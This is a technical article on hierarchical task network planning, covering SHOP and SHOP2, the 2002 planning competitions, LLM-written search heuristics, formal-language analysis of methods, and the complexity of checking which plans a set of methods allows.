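# Hierarchical task network planning: controlling how an agent pursues its goals through human-written methods

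## How a hierarchical task network planner works

In artificial intelligence, a planner is a program that takes a description of the current situation, the available actions and what someone wants, and returns a plan, which is a sequence of actions for a robot, another program or a person to carry out. Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning is one approach to planning and dates from the mid-1970s. An HTN planner starts with a task, such as travelling to a park, and breaks it into smaller and smaller tasks until only actions remain that the agent can carry out directly. People write the rules for breaking tasks down, which are called methods.

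In most other kinds of planning, the user specifies only the goal, and the planner can use any sequence of available actions that reaches it. In HTN planning, the person who writes the methods also controls how the agent reaches the goal. Designers have used this control in planning competitions, video games, evacuation planning and, more recently, agents that run on language models. Somebody has to write the methods, though, and the agent can do little that they don't cover.

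### A trip to the park

SHOP (the Simple Hierarchical Ordered Planner) and its successor SHOP2 are HTN planners from the University of Maryland. *Applications of SHOP and SHOP2* (Nau, Au and colleagues, 2005) introduces the approach with a small travel problem, in which a traveller is at home with $20 and wants to go to a park eight miles away.

The planner represents the world as a state, the set of facts that hold at one moment. In the initial state, the traveller is at home, the traveller has $20, and the park is eight miles from home.

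The traveller can do some tasks directly. These are called primitive tasks, or actions. Each has an operator, which describes when the action is possible (its preconditions) and what it changes (its effects). The example has four primitive tasks.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Walk from x to y | The traveller is at x | The traveller is at y |
| Call a taxi to x | None | The taxi is at x |
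| Ride from x to y | The traveller and the taxi are both at x | Both are at y |
| Pay the driver | Cash is at least $1.50 + $0.50 × distance | Cash falls by that amount |

"Travel from home to the park" is a compound task, meaning that no operator covers it and the planner must break it into smaller tasks. A method is a rule that lets the planner replace a compound task with specific subtasks, in a set order, when certain conditions hold. There are two methods for travel. Travel-by-foot applies when the distance is at most two miles, and its only subtask is to walk. Travel-by-taxi applies when the traveller has enough cash for the fare, and its subtasks are to call a taxi, ride in it and pay the driver.

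The planner tries travel-by-foot first, but the method does not apply because eight miles exceeds its two-mile limit. The taxi costs 1.50 + 0.50 × 8 = $5.50, which the traveller has, so the planner replaces the travel task with the three taxi subtasks. This replacement is called a decomposition, as is the whole tree that results when the planner repeats the process. All three subtasks are primitive, so the planner can simulate them in its model of the world. Calling the taxi adds the fact that a taxi is at home, which makes the ride possible. The ride moves the traveller and the taxi to the park, and paying reduces the cash from $20 to $14.50. No tasks remain, so those three actions are the plan.

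The four operators and two methods make up an HTN domain, the full set of operators and methods for one subject area. The definitions don't refer to this particular park or the $20, so they work for any journey.

### The procedure, step by step

SHOP and SHOP2 plan tasks in the order the agent will carry them out, an approach Nau and colleagues call ordered task decomposition. The planner keeps track of the current state, a list of tasks still to do, and a plan that starts out empty.

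1. If the task list is empty, return the plan.
2. Otherwise take the first task on the list.
3. If the task is primitive and its operator's preconditions hold in the current state, add the action to the plan, change the state according to the effects, and go back to step 1.
4. If the task is compound, find the methods for it whose conditions hold in the current state. Choose one, put its subtasks on the list in place of the task, and go back to step 1.
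5. If no operator or method applies, return to the most recent choice that still has an untried alternative, restore the state, list and plan as they were at that point, and take the alternative. If no alternative is left anywhere, report failure.

Step 5 is backtracking. The trip to the park never needs it, but a slightly longer trip can. Suppose the traveller has only $6 and wants to stop at a café two miles from home, then go on to the park, eight miles beyond the café. Walking and taking a taxi are both possible for the first leg. If the planner tries the taxi first, the $2.50 fare leaves $3.50, and neither method works for the second leg because it is too far to walk and the taxi costs $5.50. The planner then returns to the first leg, restores the traveller's balance to $6, chooses walking instead, and finds that $6 covers the taxi to the park. The traveller spends nothing during this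 search because the planner finishes the whole plan before anyone acts on it.

Because the planner works in execution order, it always has a description of what the state will be at the point it has reached. As Nau, Au and colleagues (2003) explain in *SHOP2*, it can therefore reason about what is true at that point instead of what might be true. A method's conditions can include arithmetic, as in the taxi fare example, or a call to outside software, such as the library of graph algorithms that SHOP2 has used to find shortest paths. A method's author can also have SHOP2 sort the ways of satisfying the method's conditions, for example cheapest first, so that the search reaches the preferred ones early.

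SHOP requires every method to put its subtasks in a strict order. SHOP2 does not, so it can mix the steps of two tasks. For example, a method for moving two packages might have two transport tasks with no order between them, each requiring an available truck. If the planner confirmed that truck 1 was available for the first package and then turned to the second package before reserving the truck, it could assign truck 1 twice. SHOP2 avoids this by following each newly chosen method down to its first action before working on any other task. The planner therefore reserves truck 1 before it considers the second package, and has to use truck 2 for that one.

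### Goals and tasks

Classical planning has no methods. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) traces it to STRIPS, a 1971 planner that solved problems for Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. *An Extensive Empirical Evaluation of Inferring Preconditions and Effects of Compound Tasks* (Olz, Lodemann et al., 2025) defines both classical and HTN planning, and the definitions differ in only a few places.

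In classical planning, a state s is a subset of a finite set of facts F. Each action a has preconditions prec(a), a set add(a) of facts that it makes true and a set del(a) of facts that it makes false. The action is applicable in s when prec(a) ⊆ s, and it leads to the state s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a). A problem consists of the actions, an initial state and a goal g ⊆ F. A sequence of actions solves the problem when each action is applicable in the state that the earlier ones produce and the last state contains every fact in g.

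An HTN problem keeps the facts, the actions and the initial state. It adds compound tasks and methods, and it starts from a list of tasks. In the simplest version, where every list has a fixed order, a method is a pair (c, t̄) of a compound task c and a sequence t̄ that may replace it. Applying the method turns the list ⟨t̄₁ c t̄₂⟩ into ⟨t̄₁ t̄ t̄₂⟩. This definition leaves out conditions on methods, such as the two-mile limit. A sequence of actions is a solution if some series of method applications turns the initial list into exactly that sequence and each action is applicable when its turn comes. Methods work like the rewriting rules of a formal grammar, with compound tasks as categories such as "noun phrase" and actions as words.

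The travel operators give different results under the two definitions. If a classical planner is given these operators and the goal that the traveller be at the park, the shortest plan is the single action of walking, because the walk operator requires only that the traveller be at the starting point. The two-mile limit belongs to the travel-by-foot method, which a classical planner does not use. Another correct classical plan is to call a taxi, ride to the park and leave without paying, since the ride has no condition about money and nothing afterwards depends on the fare. An HTN planner with the two travel methods cannot return either plan for an eight-mile trip, because the methods do not lead to them.

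A designer who preferred classical planning could repair this by putting the distance limit into the walk operator and having the ride add a new fact, that the traveller owes a fare, which the goal would then exclude. But the designer would have to anticipate and block each unwanted shortcut, whereas a hierarchical planner can produce only plans that its methods allow.

Methods also make the search faster, because a planner that follows only written routes has far fewer possibilities to try. For many users this speed has been the main attraction, but it is a separate benefit from control. Höller, Behnke and colleagues (2019) observe in *HDDL*, which proposes a common language for writing HTN problems, that many recent HTN planners no longer rely on hand-written advice to find solutions. In those systems the methods still determine which plans count as solutions, even where they do little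 to guide the search.

### What the planner leaves unchecked

If the person writing the travel-by-taxi method leaves out the ride, the method has only two subtasks, calling a taxi and paying the driver. Given the task of travelling to the park, the planner checks that the traveller has enough cash, replaces the task with these subtasks, and checks the preconditions of each action. Calling a taxi has none, and paying the driver requires only that the traveller has $5.50. The planner therefore returns a two-action plan in which the traveller pays $5.50 but stays at home. By the formal definition, this plan is a correct solution to the task of travelling to the park.

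In the pure formalism, a compound task by design has no content apart from its methods. Höller and colleagues write that it "is simply a task name" that points to the task lists that may replace it. An author could rename "travel" to "task 17" throughout and the planner would return the same plans. *More than a Name?* (Bercher, Höller and colleagues, 2016) describes standard HTN planning in the same way. According to Olz and colleagues, this formalism is still the most common one, and HDDL, which the International Planning Competition used in 2020 and 2023, also defines compound tasks this way. They call the influence of compound tasks on the state "rather opaque".

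An HTN planner therefore guarantees that the agent will use only the written methods and that, if the operators are accurate, each action will be possible when its turn comes. It doesn't guarantee that the plan will achieve what the task's name suggests, which depends on whoever wrote the methods. In *A Semantics for HTN Methods*, Goldman (2009) saw a gap here, because HTN models could enforce an organisation's procedures but the field had no account of what tasks and methods mean that would help anyone judge whether a method was correct.

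A designer can restore the check by adding a goal alongside the task list, which HDDL allows, though Höller and colleagues point out that the hierarchy alone can achieve the same effect. For example, the designer could add a final action whose precondition is that the traveller is at the park, and the faulty taxi method would then fail. Other researchers attach preconditions and effects to the compound tasks themselves.

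This looseness can also be useful. Goldman counts the ability to work with incomplete causal models among the strengths of HTN planners. For example, nothing in the travel domain explains why a passenger should pay the driver, since no later action depends on it, but the method still includes the payment. A designer who wants an agent to follow a rule whose purpose is hard to write down as facts and effects can add the required step to a method.

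### Origins

The first HTN planner was NOAH (Nets of Action Hierarchies), which Sacerdoti built at the research institute SRI. Sacerdoti (1975), in *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans*, introduced its central idea, the procedural net, which represents a plan as a set of actions with only as much ordering as they need. In *A Structure For Plans and Behavior* (1975), Sacerdoti set out the larger aim of a framework for storing expertise about actions. Tate (1976) describes a system that used NOAH to guide an apprentice mechanic through jobs such as assembling an air compressor, and that broke a step down further if the apprentice could not perform it. Tate then built Nonlin, described in *Generating Project Networks* (1977), to help people schedule projects such as building a house. NOAH could not change its choice of method once it had made one, so Nonlin kept the alternatives. Georgievski and Aiello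 (2014), in *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning*, date SIPE and O-Plan to 1984 and SHOP to 1999. The mechanic and house-building examples help explain why practitioners call methods "standard operating procedures", since a method records how people in some line of work normally do a job. According to Nau and colleagues, most practitioners would argue that this matches the way users think about their problems better than a bare list of operators does.

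Nonlin's procedure for decorating a house, for example, has six steps: fasten the plaster and plasterboard, pour the basement floor, lay the finished flooring, finish the carpentry, sand and varnish the floors, and paint. Some steps have a fixed order, such as painting before sanding and varnishing, and others do not. The procedure also includes conditions that other trades are responsible for, such as having the rough plumbing in place before plastering starts. Tate also distinguished goals from commands. Nonlin first checked whether a goal was already true or could be made true by reordering steps, and expanded it only if neither was the case. It expanded commands without this check. In today's standard formalism, all compound tasks are commands in this sense.

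### Four measures

Inspectability, predictability, authoring work and flexibility are four useful measures for comparing systems that rely on written methods. Designers who write methods hope to make a system easier to inspect and predict, but this usually takes more authoring work and makes the system less flexible.

Inspectability is how easily a person can read the methods, or the decomposition behind one plan, and tell what the agent may do and why it takes a particular step. In the travel plan, the reason for paying the driver appears one level up the tree, where the traveller is going by taxi. The US Naval Research Laboratory used this in AHEAD, a system to help intelligence analysts assess hypotheses about terrorist threats. SHOP2 built a plan to fit the hypothesis and checked each action against a database of evidence, and AHEAD turned the matches and mismatches into arguments for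 and against the hypothesis. Nau and colleagues credit the hierarchy with making those arguments coherent.

People can read the methods and still not understand them, however. Olz, Wierzba and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Improving the Comprehension of HTN Planning Domains*, gave 200 people with programming skills a short tutorial and then a small domain in which a robot arm draws the letters L and U. The participants had to work out which facts would hold at the end. Half of them also saw the preconditions and effects of the compound tasks, which a program can infer from the actions that make up those tasks. The median number of mistakes was eight without this help and six with it. The difference was significant overall (p = .03) but not for any single question, and about two thirds of the participants reported trouble understanding or completing the task. The participants were newcomers,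 so the result is weak evidence about experienced authors, but the domain was also far smaller than any in practical use.

An agent is predictable to the extent that its methods determine, before it runs, what it will do in a given situation. With the two travel methods, every plan for a single trip is either a walk of two miles or less, or a call, a ride and a payment. A classical planner with the same operators could return a ten-mile walk, an unpaid ride or a detour through a third place. In slides on hierarchical planning, Bercher lists more control over the generated plans as one reason to use a hierarchy. Working out everything the planner might produce is easy with two methods, but can be very hard with a large set of methods that call one another.

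Authoring work is the human effort of writing, testing and maintaining the domain. Nau and colleagues describe acquiring domain knowledge as a great challenge for any planner. Even operators can be difficult to write. It is easy to write that drilling makes a hole, but much harder to specify how far the hole will stray from straight and round, or when the drill bit is likely to break. Classical planners need operators too, so the extra work in HTN planning is in the methods. Georgievski and Aiello link HTN planning's controversial reputation to its methods, which can contain so much guidance that the author has already encoded a good part of the solution.

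Flexibility is the range of situations in which the agent still finds an acceptable plan, including situations that the author did not foresee. If the traveller has $4 instead of $20, the planner reports failure because the fare is too high and the walk is too long, although the walk operator itself allows an eight-mile walk. Whether that is a defect depends on the reason for the two-mile limit. If it was a doctor's order, failure is the right answer, but if it was only the author's idea of a pleasant walk, the planner has missed an acceptable plan. Nothing in the domain distinguishes the two cases. Kambhampati, Mali and Srivastava (1998), in *Hybrid Planning for Partially Hierarchical Domains*, observe that in many fields human expertise in the form of methods exists but is incomplete. They proposed planners that combine methods with planning from the actions alone, which gives up some control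 over the means in return for plans that the author never wrote down.

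## SHOP2 in the planning competitions of 2000 and 2002

The International Planning Competition has compared planning programs on shared sets of problems since 1998. In 2000 and 2002 it had a separate track for planners that used hand-written knowledge about each domain. SHOP entered this track in 2000 and SHOP2 entered it in 2002. The 2002 event is the best-documented test of how much hand-written methods help. SHOP2 solved 899 of the 904 problems available to it, more than any other entrant. The best planner without hand-written knowledge solved 372. These totals exaggerate the gap, and the teams' accounts show how much work went into the hand-written knowledge.

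### The two tracks and their results

The organisers wrote every problem in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for operators, initial states and goals. Fully automated planners had to work from the PDDL files alone. Teams in the hand-coded track could study each domain and give their planner knowledge about how to solve its problems. Long and Fox (2011), in *The 3rd International Planning Competition*, count eleven fully automated planners in 2002 and three hand-coded ones. Of the hand-coded planners, SHOP2 used methods, while TLPlan and TALPlanner used control rules in temporal logic, a notation for stating how facts may change over time.

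The domains included delivering packages by truck, flying passengers between cities, pointing satellites at targets and driving rovers across a planet. Most came in four main versions: one with plain facts only, one with quantities such as fuel, one in which actions took fixed amounts of time, and one in which how long they took depended on circumstances such as distance. Most domains also had a second set of larger problems for the hand-coded planners.

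| Planner | Hand-written knowledge | Solved | Attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHOP2 | Methods | 899 | 904 |
| TLPlan | Control rules | 894 | 894 |
| TALPlanner | Control rules | 610 | 610 |
| LPG | None | 372 | 428 |
| MIPS | None | 331 | 508 |
| FF | None | 237 | 284 |

The fully automated planners had only 508 problems to try, so they could not have matched SHOP2's total. Long and Fox describe the larger problems as beyond these planners, although FF tried 76 of them and solved 70. The table leaves out these attempts. TALPlanner solved every problem it attempted, and its total is lower because it skipped some versions.

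Speed is a fairer comparison. Long and Fox compared a leading hand-coded planner with a leading automated one in each of the four main versions, using the smaller problems that both tracks shared. The hand-coded planner was consistently faster in all four. They found no such pattern in plan quality. LPG's plans were better than TLPlan's where actions had fixed durations, and the difference between SHOP2 and LPG on the numerical problems was not significant.

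One set of satellite problems did show a large difference in quality. In most cases the stated goals required only that each satellite end up pointing at a particular target, but the organisers scored plans by how much data the satellites collected. FF reached the goals with short plans that collected no data, and MIPS collected a little. SHOP2 and TLPlan collected far more because the people who wrote SHOP2's methods and TLPlan's rules had included data collection, which the goals mostly left out.

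Long and Fox write that when a hand-coded planner does well, nobody can separate the contribution of the program from that of the knowledge its team supplied, or from how easy the program makes it to write good knowledge. At least one competitor told them that its results would have been significantly worse with less time to prepare. SHOP2's score of 899 therefore reflects both the planner and its team's work. It is good evidence that experts can write methods that make large problems solvable. Long and Fox had also hoped to assess the effort of writing the rules, but found no useful way to quantify it.

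### Steering SHOP2 with one method

In ZenoTravel, one of the 2002 domains, planes fly people between cities. It has five actions: board, debark, fly, zoom (a faster flight that burns more fuel) and refuel. SHOP2 receives an unordered set of transport tasks, one for each person and one for each plane that must finish in a particular city.

The code that Nau and colleagues published for the numerical version covers three cases of transporting a person.

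1. The person is already in the right city. There are no subtasks.
2. A plane is in the person's city. The person boards, the plane moves to the destination, and the person debarks.
3. A plane is in some other city. It moves to the person's city first, and the rest follows as in case 2.

The author can steer the planner in three ways here. The first is to write preconditions that rule options out. In case 3, SHOP2 cannot call a plane that is already committed to a different city, or one in a city where somebody still needs to travel.

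The second is the order of subtasks. The steps for one passenger always happen in the same order, but SHOP2 may fit steps from other tasks between them, except just before a step the author has marked as immediate. The ZenoTravel author left one gap, between boarding and departure, where SHOP2 can board a second passenger in the same city before the plane leaves. If every step were immediate, each plane would carry one passenger at a time.

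The third is sorting the options that remain, with a construct called sort-by. In case 2 it puts the plane with the most people on board first, which encourages sharing. In case 3 it puts the cheapest plane first, using an estimate of what it would cost to bring each plane to the passenger:

cost = w_t × n + w_f × d × b

Here w_t and w_f are the problem's weights for time and fuel, d is the distance and b is the fuel burned per mile. The number n is 1 if the plane has enough fuel and 2 if it must refuel first, because a flight and a refuelling each take one unit of time in this version. Suppose w_t is 100, w_f is 1 and planes burn 2 units of fuel per mile. For a plane 50 miles away that must refuel, the formula gives 200 + 100 = 300. For a plane 80 miles away with enough fuel, it gives 100 + 160 = 260, so SHOP2 tries the more distant plane first.

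Sorting only changes the order in which SHOP2 tries its options. If the second plane leads to a dead end, SHOP2 backtracks and tries the first. In the competition, SHOP2 stopped at the first complete plan it found, so the sorting largely determined which of the permitted plans it returned. Nau and colleagues call this approach greedy, since the lowest-cost choice now can lead to a higher-cost plan overall. SHOP2 can also keep searching for a lower-cost plan, but the team never used that option in an official trial. In their tests, the search rarely finished without a time limit, and with one it did not significantly reduce plan costs across a whole problem set. One reason they give is that they had already spent "a great deal of effort crafting the methods".

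### Methods that permit and rules that forbid

Unlike SHOP2, TLPlan and TALPlanner consider every action that is possible in the current state and use control rules to remove the bad ones. Nau and colleagues write that methods specify which parts of the search space to explore, while control rules specify which parts to avoid.

Kvarnström and Magnusson (2011), in *TALplanner in the Third International Planning Competition*, describe how they developed the rules for the plain-facts version of ZenoTravel. Their first two rules were that people board a plane only if they need to be in another city, and leave it only at their destination. With these rules, TALplanner solved a sample problem in 123 actions over 60 time steps. Every passenger arrived, but after the first few steps the planes seemed to fly at random, because no rule covered where they should go.

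The next rule allowed a plane to fly only to a city where it had some business, which meant its own final destination, a passenger's destination or a place where somebody was waiting. The plan for the sample problem shrank to 20 actions over 7 time steps. Kvarnström and Magnusson then read the plans for the 20 larger problems, looked for foolish behaviour and adjusted the rules, with these totals for the whole set:

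| Latest change to the rules | Actions | Time steps |
|---|---|---|
| Planes fly only where they have business | 7,164 | 618 |
| A plane goes to its own final destination only after everyone has arrived | 7,006 | 575 |
| It may go earlier if nobody is left to pick up and all its passengers are going there | 6,918 | 564 |
| Only one plane at a time goes to fetch waiting people | 5,075 | 434 |
| Planes refuel only when empty | 4,234 | 434 |

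Forgetting a control rule gives a planner too much freedom, which made TALPlanner's early plans wasteful, though they still reached their goals. A planner has too little freedom when a method is missing. If the ZenoTravel methods lacked case 3, a passenger in a city without a plane could travel only if a plane happened to come for somebody else. Otherwise SHOP2 would report that no plan exists, although the five actions allow one.

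A control rule that is too strict also fails in the same way as a missing method. When Kvarnström and Magnusson moved to the version in which actions take time, TALPlanner reported that none of the problems had a solution. Their rule required a plane that left a city to be at a sensible destination one time step later, but a flight now took 180 steps. They fixed this by adding a fact recording where a plane is heading. They also knew that their rule about leaving planes prevented anyone from changing planes, which might sometimes be quicker, but they kept it because it made the search much smaller.

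For a designer who wants to limit an agent's means, the important difference is that methods by default exclude an action nobody thought of, while control rules allow it. If such an action could at worst waste fuel, control rules seem the better choice, since the agent still gets the job done. If it could do serious harm, methods are safer.

Prohibitions, however, are easier to write as rules. Kvarnström and Magnusson point out that the same kind of formula can express a safety condition that must hold throughout a plan. A designer with only methods has to make sure that no combination of them breaks the condition. Nau and colleagues find it hard to say which kind of knowledge is more effective. They report the view of TLPlan's developers, Bacchus and Kabanza, that each is useful in different situations and that researchers should look into combining them.

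### What the knowledge cost to write

SHOP's team wrote its domains entirely by hand for the 2000 competition and made mistakes in two of them. SHOP then returned incorrect solutions to some problems, and the judges disqualified it from both domains. Nau and colleagues stress that proving the planning procedure correct does not prevent such errors. The proof shows only that the planner correctly handles the domain it receives, and the team had given it domains that did not match the judges' versions.

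The SHOP2 team wrote a program that translates PDDL operators into SHOP2's notation. Its output is a correct starting point, but people still have to add the knowledge that makes planning efficient. For the domain versions that involved time, the team also reworked the operators by hand so that the planner could track when each fact was last used or changed and keep conflicting actions from overlapping. TALPlanner's team translated all its domains by hand in 2002 and later called this a mistake because it was slow and error-prone.

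ZenoTravel has five actions, and the published SHOP2 domain for its numerical version runs to roughly 230 lines. About half of them describe the actions and keep track of time, and the rest are advice on moving people and planes. The team wrote a separate domain for each of the other three versions.

Hand-written knowledge can also contain unnoticed assumptions. TALPlanner's rules for the satellite domain relied on a direct turn between two targets being faster than a turn via a third. That holds for real satellites, but the organisers' program had generated the turning times at random. In one problem the direct turn took 82.860 time units, while a route through two other directions took 1.183. Kvarnström and Magnusson were surprised to find their plans considerably worse than some of their rivals', and learned the main reason only after the contest, although the other teams had noticed the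 odd times.

The SHOP2 team wrote UM-Translog-2, a large domain about moving freight, as a problem set for the 2002 competition. Nau and colleagues found it relatively straightforward to formulate with methods, but restating it in PDDL for competitors who did not use methods took several months. The PDDL version has 38 operators, and part of the difficulty was probably that packages must follow a fixed pattern. A package may go from an ordinary location up to a transport centre, on to a hub, across to another hub and down again, moving up and down through these levels only once. A method can list those steps in order, but without methods the author has to spread the pattern over the preconditions and effects of many actions.

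SHOP2's developers have a stake in this point, but the experience of TALPlanner's team supports them. Kvarnström and Magnusson had only the PDDL files and spent a lot of time working out how packages were allowed to move. They later thought it would have been better to skip the domain. The organisers gathered so little data on the domain that Long and Fox left it out of their analysis.

### The return of hierarchical planning in 2020

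Hierarchical planners did not compete again until 2020, but SHOP2 stayed in use in the meantime. *Provenance-Based Assessment of Plans in Context* (2020) lists applications in air operations, cyber security and the planning of biology experiments, and describes a successor, SHOP3.

Höller, Behnke and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Planning in the IPC*, argued for a new track with a major change that required every planner to use the same methods. If each team brought its own, they said, the competition would measure "the ingenuity of the modeller". Each planner would also be solving a different problem, because a different set of methods allows a different set of plans.

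The rule reflects a move away from seeing methods mainly as a way to speed up the search. To show that methods can be part of the problem itself, Höller and colleagues describe a transport domain in which only the methods track each truck's location and the state contains no fact about it. Without the methods, the actions in that domain would make no sense.

They also proposed that each planner return the decomposition along with its plan. Checking whether a bare list of actions follows from a set of methods is NP-complete, which means that no known procedure does it quickly in every case. A program can follow the decomposition to confirm that the planner kept to the methods, and a person can use it to see why a step is in the plan.

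The shared input language, HDDL, extends PDDL and makes some mistakes easier to catch. SHOP treats any task name without an operator as a compound task, so if an author forgets to write an operator, SHOP accepts the domain as valid and the mistake is hard to find. HDDL requires the author to declare compound tasks separately, along with the types of object they apply to. Höller and colleagues explain that a program can then warn the author about a mismatched type or a misspelled variable. *HDDL 2.1* (2023) began work on an extension for actions that take time.

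People still write the methods. *From Classical to Hierarchical* (2021) describes an effort to turn existing classical domains into hierarchical ones for the new track. The methods were easy to write for some domains, but for others it was difficult to identify any relevant methods.

All entrants in the newer competitions use the same methods, so these competitions compare planners more fairly than those of 2000 and 2002 did. But they give little evidence of what methods contribute, because no planner in the track works without them.

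### Search heuristics written by language models

When the methods are fixed, planners compete on how quickly they search the plans that the methods allow. Many use a heuristic, a function that estimates how much work remains from a given point in the search, to try the most promising options first. HyperTensioN won the 2020 track with fast search and no heuristic. In 2023, planners using heuristics from a system called PANDA won every track for problems with strictly ordered tasks.

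Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, had language models write heuristic functions. Each model received a domain's HDDL file, its smallest and largest problems, and a sample heuristic from a different domain, and returned a short Python program. The researchers ran each program on the smallest problem, discarded those that crashed or took more than a minute, and kept the one that needed the least search. They then tested the selected programs on 180 problems from seven domains, with a limit of half an hour per problem.

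The generated heuristics solved 143 problems with one model and one search algorithm fixed in advance for each domain, while two standard heuristics solved 132 and 130 in the same planner. The 143 figure is somewhat generous because it counts, for each problem, the best result among the chosen model's candidate programs. Choosing the best model and algorithm after the fact raised the total to 155, compared with 153 for PANDA's best configuration.

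Of the 928 generated heuristic programs, 365 failed a basic check and another 81 solved nothing. Meneguzzi and colleagues took the methods as given, and their planner never discards an option because of a heuristic's estimate. Even an estimate of infinity only moves the option to the back of the queue. A bad heuristic therefore wastes time and can leave a problem unsolved within the half-hour limit, but every plan the planner returns still follows the written methods.

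A heuristic can affect which permitted plan the planner finds first, as SHOP2's sorting does. In two of the seven domains, the best generated heuristics led to shorter plans than the standard ones did. How much a heuristic can change the plan depends on how much choice the methods leave. In the Towers domain, at most one method applies in any state, and every system returned plans of the same length.

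## Checking in advance which plans the methods allow

Someone who has written every method in a domain can still be wrong about which plans the methods allow, because each plan comes from a combination of methods and a handful of methods can combine in thousands of ways. SHOP's team made this mistake with two of its domains in 2000.

*Complexity Results for HTN Planning* (Erol, Hendler and Nau, 1994) gives an example of how methods can rule out an unwanted plan. An agent without a driving licence has the task of being in New York. A goal-based planner could have the agent learn to drive, get a licence and then drive there. A user who finds this unacceptable can add a condition to the driving method requiring that the agent already has a licence. But the condition blocks this plan only if no earlier task leads the agent to get a licence, so the user also has to check the rest of the domain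 for such tasks.

### Methods as a grammar

Methods work like the rules of a formal grammar, so the theory of grammars applies to them. Compound tasks are the non-terminals, the symbols that the rules replace, and actions are the terminals, which make up the finished string.

Some of these sequences are not plans, because an action's preconditions may fail when its turn comes. Höller, Behnke and colleagues, in *Language Classification of Hierarchical Planning Problems* (2014), therefore describe the set of plans as the overlap of two sets:

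D = { w : the methods can turn the initial task list into the action sequence w }

E = { a₁…aₙ : prec(aᵢ) ⊆ sᵢ₋₁ for every i }

Plans = D ∩ E

Here sᵢ is the state that the first i actions produce. D depends only on the methods and the initial tasks, while E depends only on the operators and the initial state s₀. E always belongs to the regular languages, the simplest class in the standard ranking of formal languages, because a simple machine can recognise it using one internal state for each possible state of the world and one more for failure.

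If every method puts its subtasks in a fixed order, D is context-free, like the set of correctly nested bracket strings, so the set of plans is context-free too. If no task can lead back to itself, there are only finitely many plans. If subtasks have no fixed order, the set of plans may not be context-free, because the planner can interleave their steps. Suppose a task has two unordered subtasks, one that becomes the actions a, b and one that becomes c, d. The planner can return six sequences, including a, c, b, d. A grammar with one rule for each order of the two subtasks produces only a, b, c, d and c, d, a, b.

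Methods can also impose restrictions that ordinary operators cannot. *Assessing the Expressivity of Planning Formalisms through the Comparison to Formal Languages* (Höller, Behnke and colleagues, 2016) considers an agent that should do a, b and c once each, in any order except a, then b, then c. Someone writing methods can list the five acceptable orders. In classical planning with fixed effects, any operators and goal that allow those five orders also allow the sixth.

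### A purchasing example

In this constructed example, an office assistant program has the task of buying supplies for a total of x, where x is a multiple of 100. Its author writes three methods.

| Method | Condition | Subtasks, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Small purchase | x is at most 500 | Order x, pay x |
| Approved purchase | x is above 500 | Get approval for x, order x, pay x |
| Split purchase | x = a + b | Buy a, buy b |

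Getting approval requires a manager to be in the office, and paying requires an open order for that amount. Ordering has no preconditions. Each method looks harmless alone. The first two encode the office's spending rule, and the third exists because some goods come from different suppliers.

Given the task of buying supplies for 1,200, the planner can apply these rules:

- Buy 1,200 → buy 400, buy 800
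- Buy 800 → buy 400, buy 400
- Buy 400 → order 400, pay 400

The resulting plan has three orders and three payments of 400, with no approval. Each step follows a method that the author wrote.

Each plan for 1,200 corresponds to one way of writing 12 as an ordered sum of positive whole numbers, where each unit stands for 100, so there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 plans. In 1,793 of them no part is above 500, so nobody approves anything.

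Ordinary testing could easily miss this. If the planner tries the methods in the order listed and a manager is in the office, it returns a plan to get approval, place one order and pay. If no manager is in, the approval action's precondition fails, so the planner backtracks to the split method and returns one of the 1,793 plans without approval. The manager's absence removes from E every sequence that includes an approval, which reduces D ∩ E from 2,048 plans to those 1,793.

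Stating the intended result of the task would not help either. Bercher and colleagues describe checks that compare a compound task's preconditions and effects with the plans its methods produce. If an author gave "buy" the effect that the office has its supplies, the three small orders would pass these checks, because they do deliver the supplies and the fault is in how the program buys them.

To repair the domain, the author can separate the decision about approval from the work of ordering:

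- Buy x → fulfil x, if x is at most 500
- Buy x → get approval for x, fulfil x, if x is above 500
- Fulfil x → order x, pay x
- Fulfil x → fulfil a, fulfil b, if x = a + b

Only one rule now applies to buying 1,200, and it starts with approval. The program can still split the order between suppliers afterwards, so there are still 2,048 plans, all of which begin with approval. If the manager is out, the planner reports failure, as the spending rule requires.

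The repair only covers splitting within a single task. A user who gives the program three separate tasks of 400 still gets three purchases without approval. To prevent this, the author could keep a running total in the state and give the order action a precondition that blocks it when the total would pass 500 without approval. This puts the limit in the operators, so it holds for any methods that use them.

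### How hard the general question is

Counting worked in the purchasing example because every split produces smaller amounts, so the splitting must stop. In general, a task can lead back to itself without limit. Erol and colleagues proved that no procedure can always decide whether an HTN problem has a plan, a question known as plan existence. A search will eventually find a plan if there is one, but it may run forever if there is none.

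Their proof relies on the known result that no procedure can always decide whether two context-free grammars share a string. They turn each grammar into a set of methods and give the planner both starting tasks, with no order between them. For each letter, one action lets the first grammar produce it and another lets the second grammar match it. Preconditions make these actions alternate, so the second grammar must match each letter before the first produces another. A plan therefore exists exactly when the grammars share a string.

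Every method in this construction has at most two subtasks, in a fixed order. The planner's only freedom is to interleave the two starting tasks, which is enough to make the question undecidable. Erol and colleagues note that this may seem surprising, since the number of states is finite. In classical planning, a shortest plan never visits the same state twice, which limits the search. A compound task, however, may require the agent to pass through the same state many times.

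If the initial tasks are also in a fixed order, the question is decidable. A program can build a table that records, for every task and every pair of states, whether the task can take the agent from one state to the other. It starts with the actions, uses the methods to add entries for compound tasks, and stops when a full pass adds nothing. With n facts there are 2ⁿ states and 4ⁿ pairs, so ten facts give about a million pairs per task and twenty give about a trillion.

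Alford, Bercher and Aha (2015), in *Tight Bounds for HTN Planning*, proved that deciding whether a plan exists is EXPTIME-complete for totally ordered domains that are ground, meaning that they name every object and amount instead of using variables. Any algorithm for this problem therefore takes exponential time in the worst case. The proof encodes a machine that succeeds only if all its possible continuations succeed. A method tries each continuation in turn, undoing its changes before trying the next.

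An author who cares about control will usually ask whether a forbidden action can ever appear in a plan. This is at least as hard as plan existence, as a short reduction shows:

1. Take any HTN problem P.
2. Invent a new action f with no preconditions or effects.
3. Put f after all the other tasks in the initial list, and leave the methods unchanged.
4. A plan containing f now exists exactly when P has a plan.

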